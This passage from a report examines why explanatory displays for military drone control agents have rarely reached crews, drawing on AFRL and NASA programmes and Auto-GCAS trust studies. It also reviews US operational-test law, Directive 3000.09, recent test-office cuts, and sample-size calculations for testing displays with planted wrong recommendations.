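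The idea of calling plays may have spread further than the software. Pongracic and colleagues quote one expert at the Australian trials who thought the system "needs to proliferate" into counter-drone equipment. Three years later, Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, listed play calling as an approach the laboratory was applying in new displays for Medusa, an Air Force command network for defence against drones. Inside Defense describes Medusa as a variant of an Army system for precision fires. It also reports that the Air Force connected anti-drone weapons to the network for an exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a test wing evaluated more than 20 such systems.

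The exercise is evidence that the Air Force was testing the network, but it does not show that anyone used play-calling displays there. IMPACT's influence is also uncertain, because Lyons did not name it and researchers had proposed play calling for drones by 2004, a decade before IMPACT.

AFRL's *Project BOAR* (2024) describes a later system with a similar purpose, a single station for directing land, air, sea and undersea vehicles. At the 2023 Air Force Marathon in Ohio, the team inspected a roof and an aircraft, sent information to the race's command centre, and handled four real requests, including one to identify an unknown drone flying along the route. Air Force Materiel Command says Travis Air Force Base in California was the second base to test the system.

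According to AFRL, three Air Force wings were considering BOAR's equipment as a basis for flying several small drones beyond the operator's sight. That is more interest from possible users than is publicly recorded for IMPACT, but the wings had not committed to buying the equipment. The factsheet does not mention IMPACT. It describes combining video feeds into one picture, but not any display of why the software chose a particular drone. There appears to be no public record of IMPACT itself in a funded programme in service.

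### Vigilant Spirit and a Navy alternative

AFRL had an older station, Vigilant Spirit, which also lets one operator control several aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL Shares UAV Software to Further Research* (2017), the service wanted software it could modify, because drone manufacturers typically do not let customers change their source code. By 2017 the Air Force had used Vigilant Spirit in training as well as research and had agreements that let five companies work with it.

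Greg Feitshans, the programme's director, said the software had been through "many hours" of simulations and flight tests on various aircraft, mainly in research, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force enlists industry's help to mature UAV control technology*. An early description of the station also mentions combat missions, so some unit may have used it in operations, but the mention is too vague to count as evidence of a funded programme.

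AFRL also tried to license the software. In a presentation to possible customers, Metzger advertised that a single crew could control up to seven aircraft. Applied Navigation took a licence and announced it through sUAS News. The announcement, *Applied Navigation inks deal with AFRL* (2020), called Vigilant Spirit "largely unknown in the commercial world" more than two years after the Air Force had publicised its sharing scheme.

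Later systems seem to have reused Vigilant Spirit's ideas more than the station itself. Rowe and colleagues credit it as a source of software engineering principles and concepts they used in Fusion. Vigilant Spirit's clearest influence on stations built by others came through NASA, which used it to test traffic displays.

In *UAS Interface, Selection, Training Technologies (U-ASISTT)*, Morrison, Ewart and colleagues describe CaSHMI, a prototype Navy interface for managing air and undersea vehicles from one screen. They expected two Navy programmes to adopt it, including one that controls payloads launched from submarines. Serving operators and other experts commented on the design in a series of workshops, and parts of the prototype controlled real vehicles in exercises in 2016.

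The evidence that CaSHMI would help operators was thinner. The team estimated task times with a standard model of how long people take to perceive, think and act. It predicted that CaSHMI would be faster for adjusting altitude and speed and for monitoring routes, but not for adjusting a holding pattern. Such estimates can show that a screen needs too many clicks, but not whether an operator will spot a bad plan. The intended move into two programmes also does not establish that crews received the interface.

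### The Reaper's own station

In 2007, Raytheon offered a complete replacement for the Predator's control station. According to AIN's *New UAV control system may cut Predator losses*, the Air Force had by then lost 56 of its first 120 Predators, mostly in accidents. Raytheon hired two former Predator operators to help its engineers design a better station.

Many of the changes addressed faults investigators had found. The old station reported a problem as a line of code, which the crew had to look up in a manual, whereas Raytheon's showed a picture of the aircraft with failed parts in red. Crews could call up checklists on the screen. Raytheon arranged the controls to prevent a repeat of the Nogales accident. A moving box showed where the pilot had just turned the aircraft or pointed the camera, before the delayed video showed the change. Raytheon also claimed one station could control up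 to eight aircraft.

Raytheon believed the design would dramatically reduce losses, but no crew had flown operations with it, and the company was still looking for its first customer. It planned to begin the nine-month flight certification once it had one. General Atomics, which supplied the Predator together with its stations, had not embraced the idea. Raytheon may have sold the design or parts of it later, but General Atomics still supplies and upgrades stations for the Reaper.

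The current upgrade is to the Block 30 station, which General Atomics designed for the MQ-9A Reaper. The US Air Force, the US Marine Corps and several other countries' armed forces use it. The newer MQ-9B needed a more powerful station. In an announcement carried by sUAS News, *GA-ASI Adapts Ground Control Station To Fly MQ-9B* (2026), General Atomics said it was adapting Block 30 to fly both aircraft and expected to begin flight tests by the end of the year. The upgrade lets customers keep their existing terminals, as Novelly (2026) also reports in *General Atomics plans upgrade so ground stations can fly newer MQ-9 drones*.

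The work consists of new data link equipment and software to match the MQ-9B. The announcement does not mention new displays or how Block 30 improved on earlier stations, so we cannot tell from it whether crews still face the faults described in the accident reports.

General Atomics says crews will be able to switch the station easily from one aircraft to the other. The 2012 Nevada crash followed a faulty changeover of this kind, so testers should check that the upgraded station shows the crew which aircraft it is set up to fly.

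### The F-16 system that pilots learned to trust

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not react in time, perhaps because they are disoriented or unconscious, the software takes control and pulls the aircraft up. As the takeover approaches, two arrow-like marks called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's display, so the pilot can see that the software is about to intervene.

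The Air Force introduced the system in September 2014 after decades of development, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) presents the long delay as an example of distrust leading to deaths, but pilots had a legitimate worry that the system might take control when nothing was wrong. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) examined how the system's development, and the culture and organisation around it, affected trust. Test pilots' trust depended partly on software that avoided unnecessary interventions and on a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what they would have done.

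Researchers then followed F-16 pilots for three years. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed them about subjects including how well they understood the system, what they thought of the cockpit display, and which stories they had heard. Lyons gives the results for each year:

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
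|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. Most pilots therefore came to trust it without needing it. Their trust came partly from stories, especially a video of the system saving a student pilot, which Lyons says became "kind of legendary". Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them trigger a recovery themselves, so they knew how the manoeuvre felt.

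Pilots liked the chevrons from the start because they made the system more predictable. But the display did not teach pilots everything they needed to know. In the first year, many still knew little about the system and were confused by it, and some units flew with it switched off. By the third year, instructors had made the system part of the curriculum, and pilots used the chevrons in training and operations for attacking ground targets.

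We cannot tell how much of the rise in trust came from the chevrons. No group flew without them, and the system's record, its training and its reputation all improved during the same years. Fewer pilots took part each year, so some of the increase could reflect which pilots kept responding. But the study covered hundreds of operational pilots who were trusting the system with their own lives, which no laboratory experiment on transparency can match. Their trust also seems to have followed the system's performance, since it was moderate when errors were common and rose as the number of saves grew. This pattern is consistent with calibrated trust, although the study did not test whether pilots could tell a necessary intervention from an unnecessary one.

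Auto-GCAS is an agent in a narrow sense, since it acts on the pilot's behalf. The chevrons show what it will do next, which puts them at Level 3 of the SAT model. They don't show why it will act, but the pilot hardly needs to be told, since the only possible reason is that the ground is close. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no such cue for MCAS.

The system's success is weaker evidence for displays that explain a choice between routes, because a slightly better search plan doesn't produce anything as memorable as a video of a saved pilot. The trust research also came after the basic design. Lyons reports that the laboratory gave its findings to engineers to improve a system that pilots were already using.

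### Traffic displays for drone pilots

A pilot in a cockpit must look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, which a pilot in a control station cannot do. *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System* calls this a primary barrier to flying drones in ordinary US airspace. A committee of RTCA, which writes aviation standards, set out to define what a detect-and-avoid system would have to show its pilot instead.

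To help the committee set minimum requirements, NASA measured how various display features affected pilots' ability to stay clear of traffic, as Fern explains. It compared basic displays with more advanced ones and tested whether the display's location mattered. For one experiment, NASA used Vigilant Spirit as the station and recruited 16 active-duty drone pilots, who averaged 1,100 hours flying drones in military operations.

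Some of the displays included bands, which mark the headings or altitudes that would bring the drone too close to another aircraft. RTCA's committee decided to require them. The bands helped again in later tests for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which used a more varied group of pilots and different station designs. Before those tests, the FAA had chosen eight volunteers from an Air National Guard wing for one of its display studies, as Ball (2016) reports in *US Air National Guard Pilots Help FAA Develop UAS Detect and Avoid*.

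Researchers also tested some of the conditions that transparency experiments usually leave out. Williams gave detect-and-avoid alerts to 32 pilots who had little reason to expect other traffic, and varied whether the alerts appeared in their primary field of view. NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) covers flights with real aircraft that used Vigilant Spirit on the ground, and includes data link latency among its topics. Across the programme, researchers changed the people, the station and the conditions step by step, though no single experiment combined all these changes.

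This was probably easier than transferring a whole station because the research produced a rule that any manufacturer could implement in its own software, without adopting NASA's. It also helped that the question was narrow and that researchers could easily measure whether pilots kept clear and how quickly they responded. The see-and-avoid regulation gave everyone a reason to want an answer.

Like a transparent agent, the bands show the predicted outcome of each choice, and the pilot can check them against the traffic on the same screen. But the pilot chooses the manoeuvre, so there is no agent's plan to explain. A system that recommended a particular turn would be closer to the laboratory tasks. The standard is for flying among civil traffic, so we cannot infer from it how many military stations have such a display, or what crews see in a war zone.

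### Drones that fly with fighters

Collaborative combat aircraft are drones that will accompany crewed fighters. Defense One reported in June 2026 that Anduril and General Atomics had won Air Force contracts to build the first of them. A pilot may direct one of these drones while flying another aircraft.

AFRL was studying this problem years earlier. Lyons's 2021 briefing lists research on controlling drones from a fighter and on transferring authority over groups of them, including for Skyborg, an earlier Air Force programme for autonomous combat drones. It also lists transparency in machine-learning systems as a new research area for that year. This suggests that Air Force researchers thought explanations were relevant, but the briefing does not describe what a fighter pilot would see.

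Companies are also demonstrating software that commands several kinds of vehicle at once. Lockheed Martin showed its MDCX software to the Royal Navy at Predannack in England, where the commander of the host air station stressed the need to work early with front-line crews. The company promises faster detection and response across air, sea and other domains. A company can demonstrate that its software coordinates vehicles quickly without showing that it explains to operators why it assigned them as it did.

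A display that explains a combat drone's decisions would reveal how the drone picks routes and ranks threats, so an air force has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a public example would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. A fighter pilot using such a display would probably have even less time to read than the operators in the laboratory, so brief cues like the chevrons seem more promising than a paragraph of explanation.

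### Why so little has got through

Proprietary software is part of the reason. A researcher cannot add a display to a station if its manufacturer controls the code, and Raytheon had to persuade customers to replace equipment that came with the aircraft. But AFRL offered Vigilant Spirit to anyone who would sign an agreement, and access to its code was evidently not enough to create demand for it.

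The practice of buying each aircraft together with its own station explains more, because the service gets a new interface with each purchase even when the work is nearly the same. Alicia, Plumlee and colleagues (2009) compared the tasks of Predator operators with those of operators of the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in *Design of a Common UAS Operator Interface*. All 28 emergency tasks were identical, as were 26 of the Predator's 27 tasks on the way to a mission. The phase with the least overlap was handing over control, where 29 tasks matched, out of 43 for the Predator and 40 for the Global Hawk.

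The comparison left out mission-specific tasks, where an agent's plans would differ most, so it is stronger evidence for a common station than for a common explanatory display. It still suggests that interfaces vary more because of how services buy aircraft than because of what operators have to do. A display shared by several aircraft may not be in any program's budget, even if all of them would benefit from it.

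Research funding is also unreliable. In a magazine about its human-performance work, AFRL (2026) describes managers who had to adapt their programmes after the laboratory's funding was redirected partway through the year. AFRL does not report that this stopped any control station, but a project that depends on yearly research money is easier to drop than equipment a squadron already uses. Good simulator results do not by themselves provide money for the next stage. Army researchers reported that their SCORCH interface improved situation awareness and performance in simulator experiments without adding to workload, and, according to Ficken, the programme was due to conclude in May 2018.

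The lack of a written requirement is probably the most important explanation. Detect-and-avoid research had a regulation behind it, and Auto-GCAS had an obvious purpose in preventing fatal crashes. Money for an explanatory display could instead go to better data links, simpler controls or more crews. Unless a service requires in writing that operators can see why an agent recommends a plan, a manufacturer can leave the display out and still meet its contract.

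Such a requirement is hard to justify when the evidence of benefit is weak. The evaluations of IMPACT did not isolate the effect of its explanations, the case for CaSHMI rested largely on a model, and the experiments with students gave conflicting results on whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Better evidence would require trained crews and realistic equipment, which are much easier for researchers to get once a service has decided it wants the display.

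## How is a military interface tested before crews depend on it?

A US armed service must put a major weapon system through an operational test before buying it in quantity. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". None of the transparency experiments would qualify, because they tested students rather than typical military users and their data links never failed.

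### What the law requires

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) first approves the test plan in writing. After the test, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. Until the test is complete, the military service can buy only small early batches, called low-rate initial production.

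Under another part of the U.S. Code, an assessment based only on simulation, computer modelling or programme documents does not count as this test. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only if the Pentagon plans for them to operate or support the system in combat too. A trial like the last OFFSET exercise would not qualify, because the system's developers gave the orders.

These rules are strict, but an explanatory display could easily reach crews without first meeting them. The rules cover major programmes and others that the Director designates, and a software update to an existing station may be neither. A service can also put equipment into use before the Director has reported. The report then follows "as soon as practicable", by which time crews may have depended on the interface for months.

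The test also evaluates the system as a whole. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* lists typical operators, a realistic threat, end-to-end testing and, "when appropriate", a baseline evaluation among its considerations. Without a baseline for comparison, a control station could pass even if operators never read its explanatory display.

Congress amended the law on the test office in December 2025 but did not change the definition of an operational test, according to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the statute updated in April 2026. The Secretary of Defense must now request enough money for the office to do its job. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* show that the same act created an alternative test pathway. The Director must use it for any of three named programmes that the Pentagon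 buys under its faster rules for software. If control-station software is put on that pathway too, the Pentagon may test new displays differently from the classic field test.

### Rules for the interface itself

The most relevant policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It sets three requirements for the interface operators use to make decisions about engaging targets. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example by clearly seeing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

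The later version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* adds an example about who does what and replaces the 2012 version's "traceable" with "transparent". The example describes almost exactly what the Reaper crew at Kanoya lacked.

None of the three requirements obliges the interface to show why an agent recommends something. In the SAT model, a good Level 1 display could satisfy all three if it also announced the system's next action. A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), in notes on the directive for the Center for a New American Security, points out that this clause was also new and links it to the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks. But the relevant personnel could be engineers or auditors, who have days to examine a system.

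The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an agent that plans routes for a surveillance drone. It also sets no pass mark, so two testers could reasonably disagree about whether the same screen is "readily understandable", and neither would have to count how many bad recommendations operators accepted.

MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's human-engineering standard, is much more specific about hardware. Revision H, published in September 2020, gives design criteria for controls, displays, labels, alarms and workspaces, which a service can make binding by citing them in a contract. The standard is meant to prevent faults like the unlabelled levers at Syracuse, which were an inch apart. An inspector can check for labels and measure the gap between levers, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a list of reasons helps an operator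 reject a bad route.

Waraich, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) warned in *Minimizing Human Factors Mishaps in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a standard written specifically for drone control stations was still years away. ASTM, which publishes voluntary technical standards, is still drafting one, numbered WK90326. According to ASTM's *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, it will set minimum requirements for stations whose crew cannot see the automated aircraft they are flying.

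ASTM's scope statement neither includes nor excludes military use, so an armed service could presumably adopt the standard but would not have to. The statement leaves requirements for controlling several aircraft to other documents. This is a large omission for agent transparency because controlling several aircraft is the main military use of these agents.

### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that redundant and non-essential work in the office was hindering quick delivery of the best systems. He expected to save $300 million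 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, of which 106 were filled (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). It has since regained a few. The breakdown by area in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, adds up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The air warfare group, which seems most likely to deal with drones, fell from 14 posts to four and then rose to six.

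The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense noted that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. A tester who knows little about jamming will struggle to judge whether a test of a control station's data link was realistic. A stopped support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

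The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes the drop partly to completed tests, cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it.

Programmes on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition may be a bigger gap in oversight. In a critical letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress cite GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026. They also complain that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Those reports were one of the few places where outsiders could learn that a fielded system had performed badly in testing.

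The evidence that the cuts have caused harm is still indirect. Much of it comes from staff describing their own workload, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. No public case shows that a poor control station reached crews because of the cuts, although such a case would probably take years to become known.

A separate GAO review in December 2025 recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' comments throughout development. This would suit interfaces well, since a confusing display is much cheaper to fix before the software is finished. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, but had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

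### What the National Academies asked for

In 2021, a committee of the US National Academies released *Human-AI Teaming*, a report for the Air Force on how people work with AI systems. Mica Endsley, whose levels of situation awareness are the basis of the SAT model, chaired the committee. It distinguished displays that help people follow what an AI system is doing from explanations of how the system reached a result. It asked for research into what people need to know about an AI system, when they need to know it and how to present it.

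Researchers have since worked on parts of this agenda. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested whether people do better when they can choose when to see a fuller display, and Pharmer and colleagues tested displayed confidence. Both studies used students. The published experiments have made little progress on the harder part, which is finding out what trained crews need in their own working conditions.

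### From the laboratory to the flight line

Determining whether a display will help a crew takes a series of studies, each of which can resolve a different doubt. The cheapest studies should come first, so that researchers can reject weak displays before they need a squadron for testing.

| Step | What a good result can rule out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with novices | That the display cannot improve decisions at all | Whether professionals need it |
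| Simulation with experts | That it only teaches beginners the task | Fatigue, poor links, very rare errors |
| Full-length simulated shifts with a slow or broken link | That the benefit vanishes after a few hours, or when information arrives late | Problems nobody thought to simulate |
| Live trial | That it becomes unusable with real vehicles, radios and weather | How often crews catch rare errors |
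| Logging in service | That crews have stopped opening it, or that the agent errs more often than expected | What crews would have done without it |

Testing in steps works best if the agent and its wrong recommendations stay the same throughout. If the display helps students reject bad routes but doesn't help experts who see identical routes, experience is the likely reason. If the team also changes the agent, as happened between the nuclear experiments, it can't tell whether experience or the new agent caused the difference.

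A bad result should not always end the series of tests. The students in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* were still learning to read the fuller display when their sessions ended, so a team might give novices a second day of practice before rejecting it. But if a display makes people accept more wrong recommendations, I would want a very good reason to take it any further.

The third step would add the most to the existing evidence. Crews would work whole shifts in a simulator, half of them with the explanatory display, while the experimenters delayed some messages and cut the link without warning. If the display helped in the second hour but had stopped helping by the tenth, the team would know that the display needs a better alert or that the crews need shorter shifts.

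A live trial needs both versions of the display and some planted errors, which the 2018 trials in Australia did not have. The errors must be harmless, such as a search of the wrong stretch of coast, and a safety officer must be ready to cancel the order. Even a long live trial will produce few such errors, but it is good at exposing things the simulator's designers left out, such as sunlight on the screen or an alert that sounds like another machine in the room.

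After the display enters service, the station should record each recommendation, whether the operator opened the explanation, what the operator decided and how well the link was working. Directive 3000.09 already provides a policy basis for this by making DOT&E responsible for setting standards for data collection after weapons reach the field. The records cannot show whether a rejected plan would have worked, but introducing the display at a few stations at a time, in random order, would allow a fair comparison between crews with and without it.

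### How many wrong recommendations does a test need?

Suppose that crews reject 70% of an agent's wrong recommendations with the old display, and that the new display raises this to 80%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (its statistical power), and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists. The standard approximation for the number of wrong recommendations it needs per display is:

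$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the required sample size.

Testing the two displays requires 580 wrong recommendations in total. If the agent errs once in 1,000 recommendations, the rate assumed earlier for a reliable agent, crews would have to judge 580,000 recommendations to encounter that many errors. At 50 recommendations per shift, this would take 11,600 shifts, or more than ten years at one control station working three shifts a day.

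A fleet of twenty stations working around the clock could get through 11,600 shifts faster, in a little over six months. But somebody would still have to find the 580 wrong recommendations among the 580,000, without relying on whether the crew rejected them. At one minute per recommendation, that would take nearly 9,700 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the 290 decisions are independent, which they are not if the same people make many of them. Suppose each operator uses one display and judges ten wrong recommendations, and lasting differences between operators account for a tenth of the variation in the results. The team then needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 550 per display, which means 55 operators for each display instead of 29. The team would need fewer operators if each one used both displays, because an operator's usual level of care would then affect the results for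 both.

Comparing experts with novices is even harder. To show that a ten-point benefit among novices disappears among experts, the team has to estimate the benefit for each and subtract one from the other. That takes four groups, each with roughly twice as many decisions as a single comparison needs, or about 2,300 decisions in all.

### Planting errors, and what it costs

Planting wrong recommendations in a simulation is the only practical way to get enough of them. It also solves the checking problem, because the experimenter knows which ones are wrong, and no aircraft is lost if the operator accepts one. The table shows how quickly the test shrinks for the example's 580 wrong recommendations.

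| Wrong recommendations | What an operator meets | Shifts needed for both displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 20 shifts | 11,600 |
| 1 in 200 | One every four shifts | 2,320 |
| 1 in 50 | One per shift | 580 |
| 1 in 10 | Five per shift | 116 |

Each test down the table costs less to run but is less like real work, because more frequent errors keep operators checking. The test could therefore show that an explanation helps a suspicious operator without showing that a trusting one would read it.

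Planting a single error after a long run of correct recommendations, as suggested earlier, keeps the error surprising. But each operator then supplies only one useful decision, so the example would need 580 operators. The whole population that Chappelle and colleagues approached for their survey of Predator and Reaper crews was only about 2,200 people.

A more practical test would plant errors at two rates, say 1 in 10 for some crews and 1 in 50 for others, and check whether the display helps less when errors are rarer. If the benefit is the same at both rates, there is some reason to expect it at 1 in 1,000. If it shrinks at the lower rate, the team should assume that it shrinks further in service. Either conclusion is an extrapolation and could be wrong if crews form habits that take months to develop.

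Planted errors are also limited to those that experimenters can think of. An experimenter can easily leave a storm off the agent's map, but it is much harder to invent the strange mistakes a neural network will make in unfamiliar terrain, and operators may be worst at catching those. Errors collected from earlier trials and service logs would be better for testing than invented ones, which is another reason to start logging early.

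Airport security partly offsets the rarity of real weapons by inserting pictures of fictional ones into the X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A control station could similarly insert false recommendations during quiet periods, cancel any that the operator accepted, and explain them straight afterwards. This would keep crews checking recommendations and measure how well they do it. But a planted recommendation takes up attention that a real one might need, and if the cancellation failed, a real aircraft would carry out a deliberately wrong plan.
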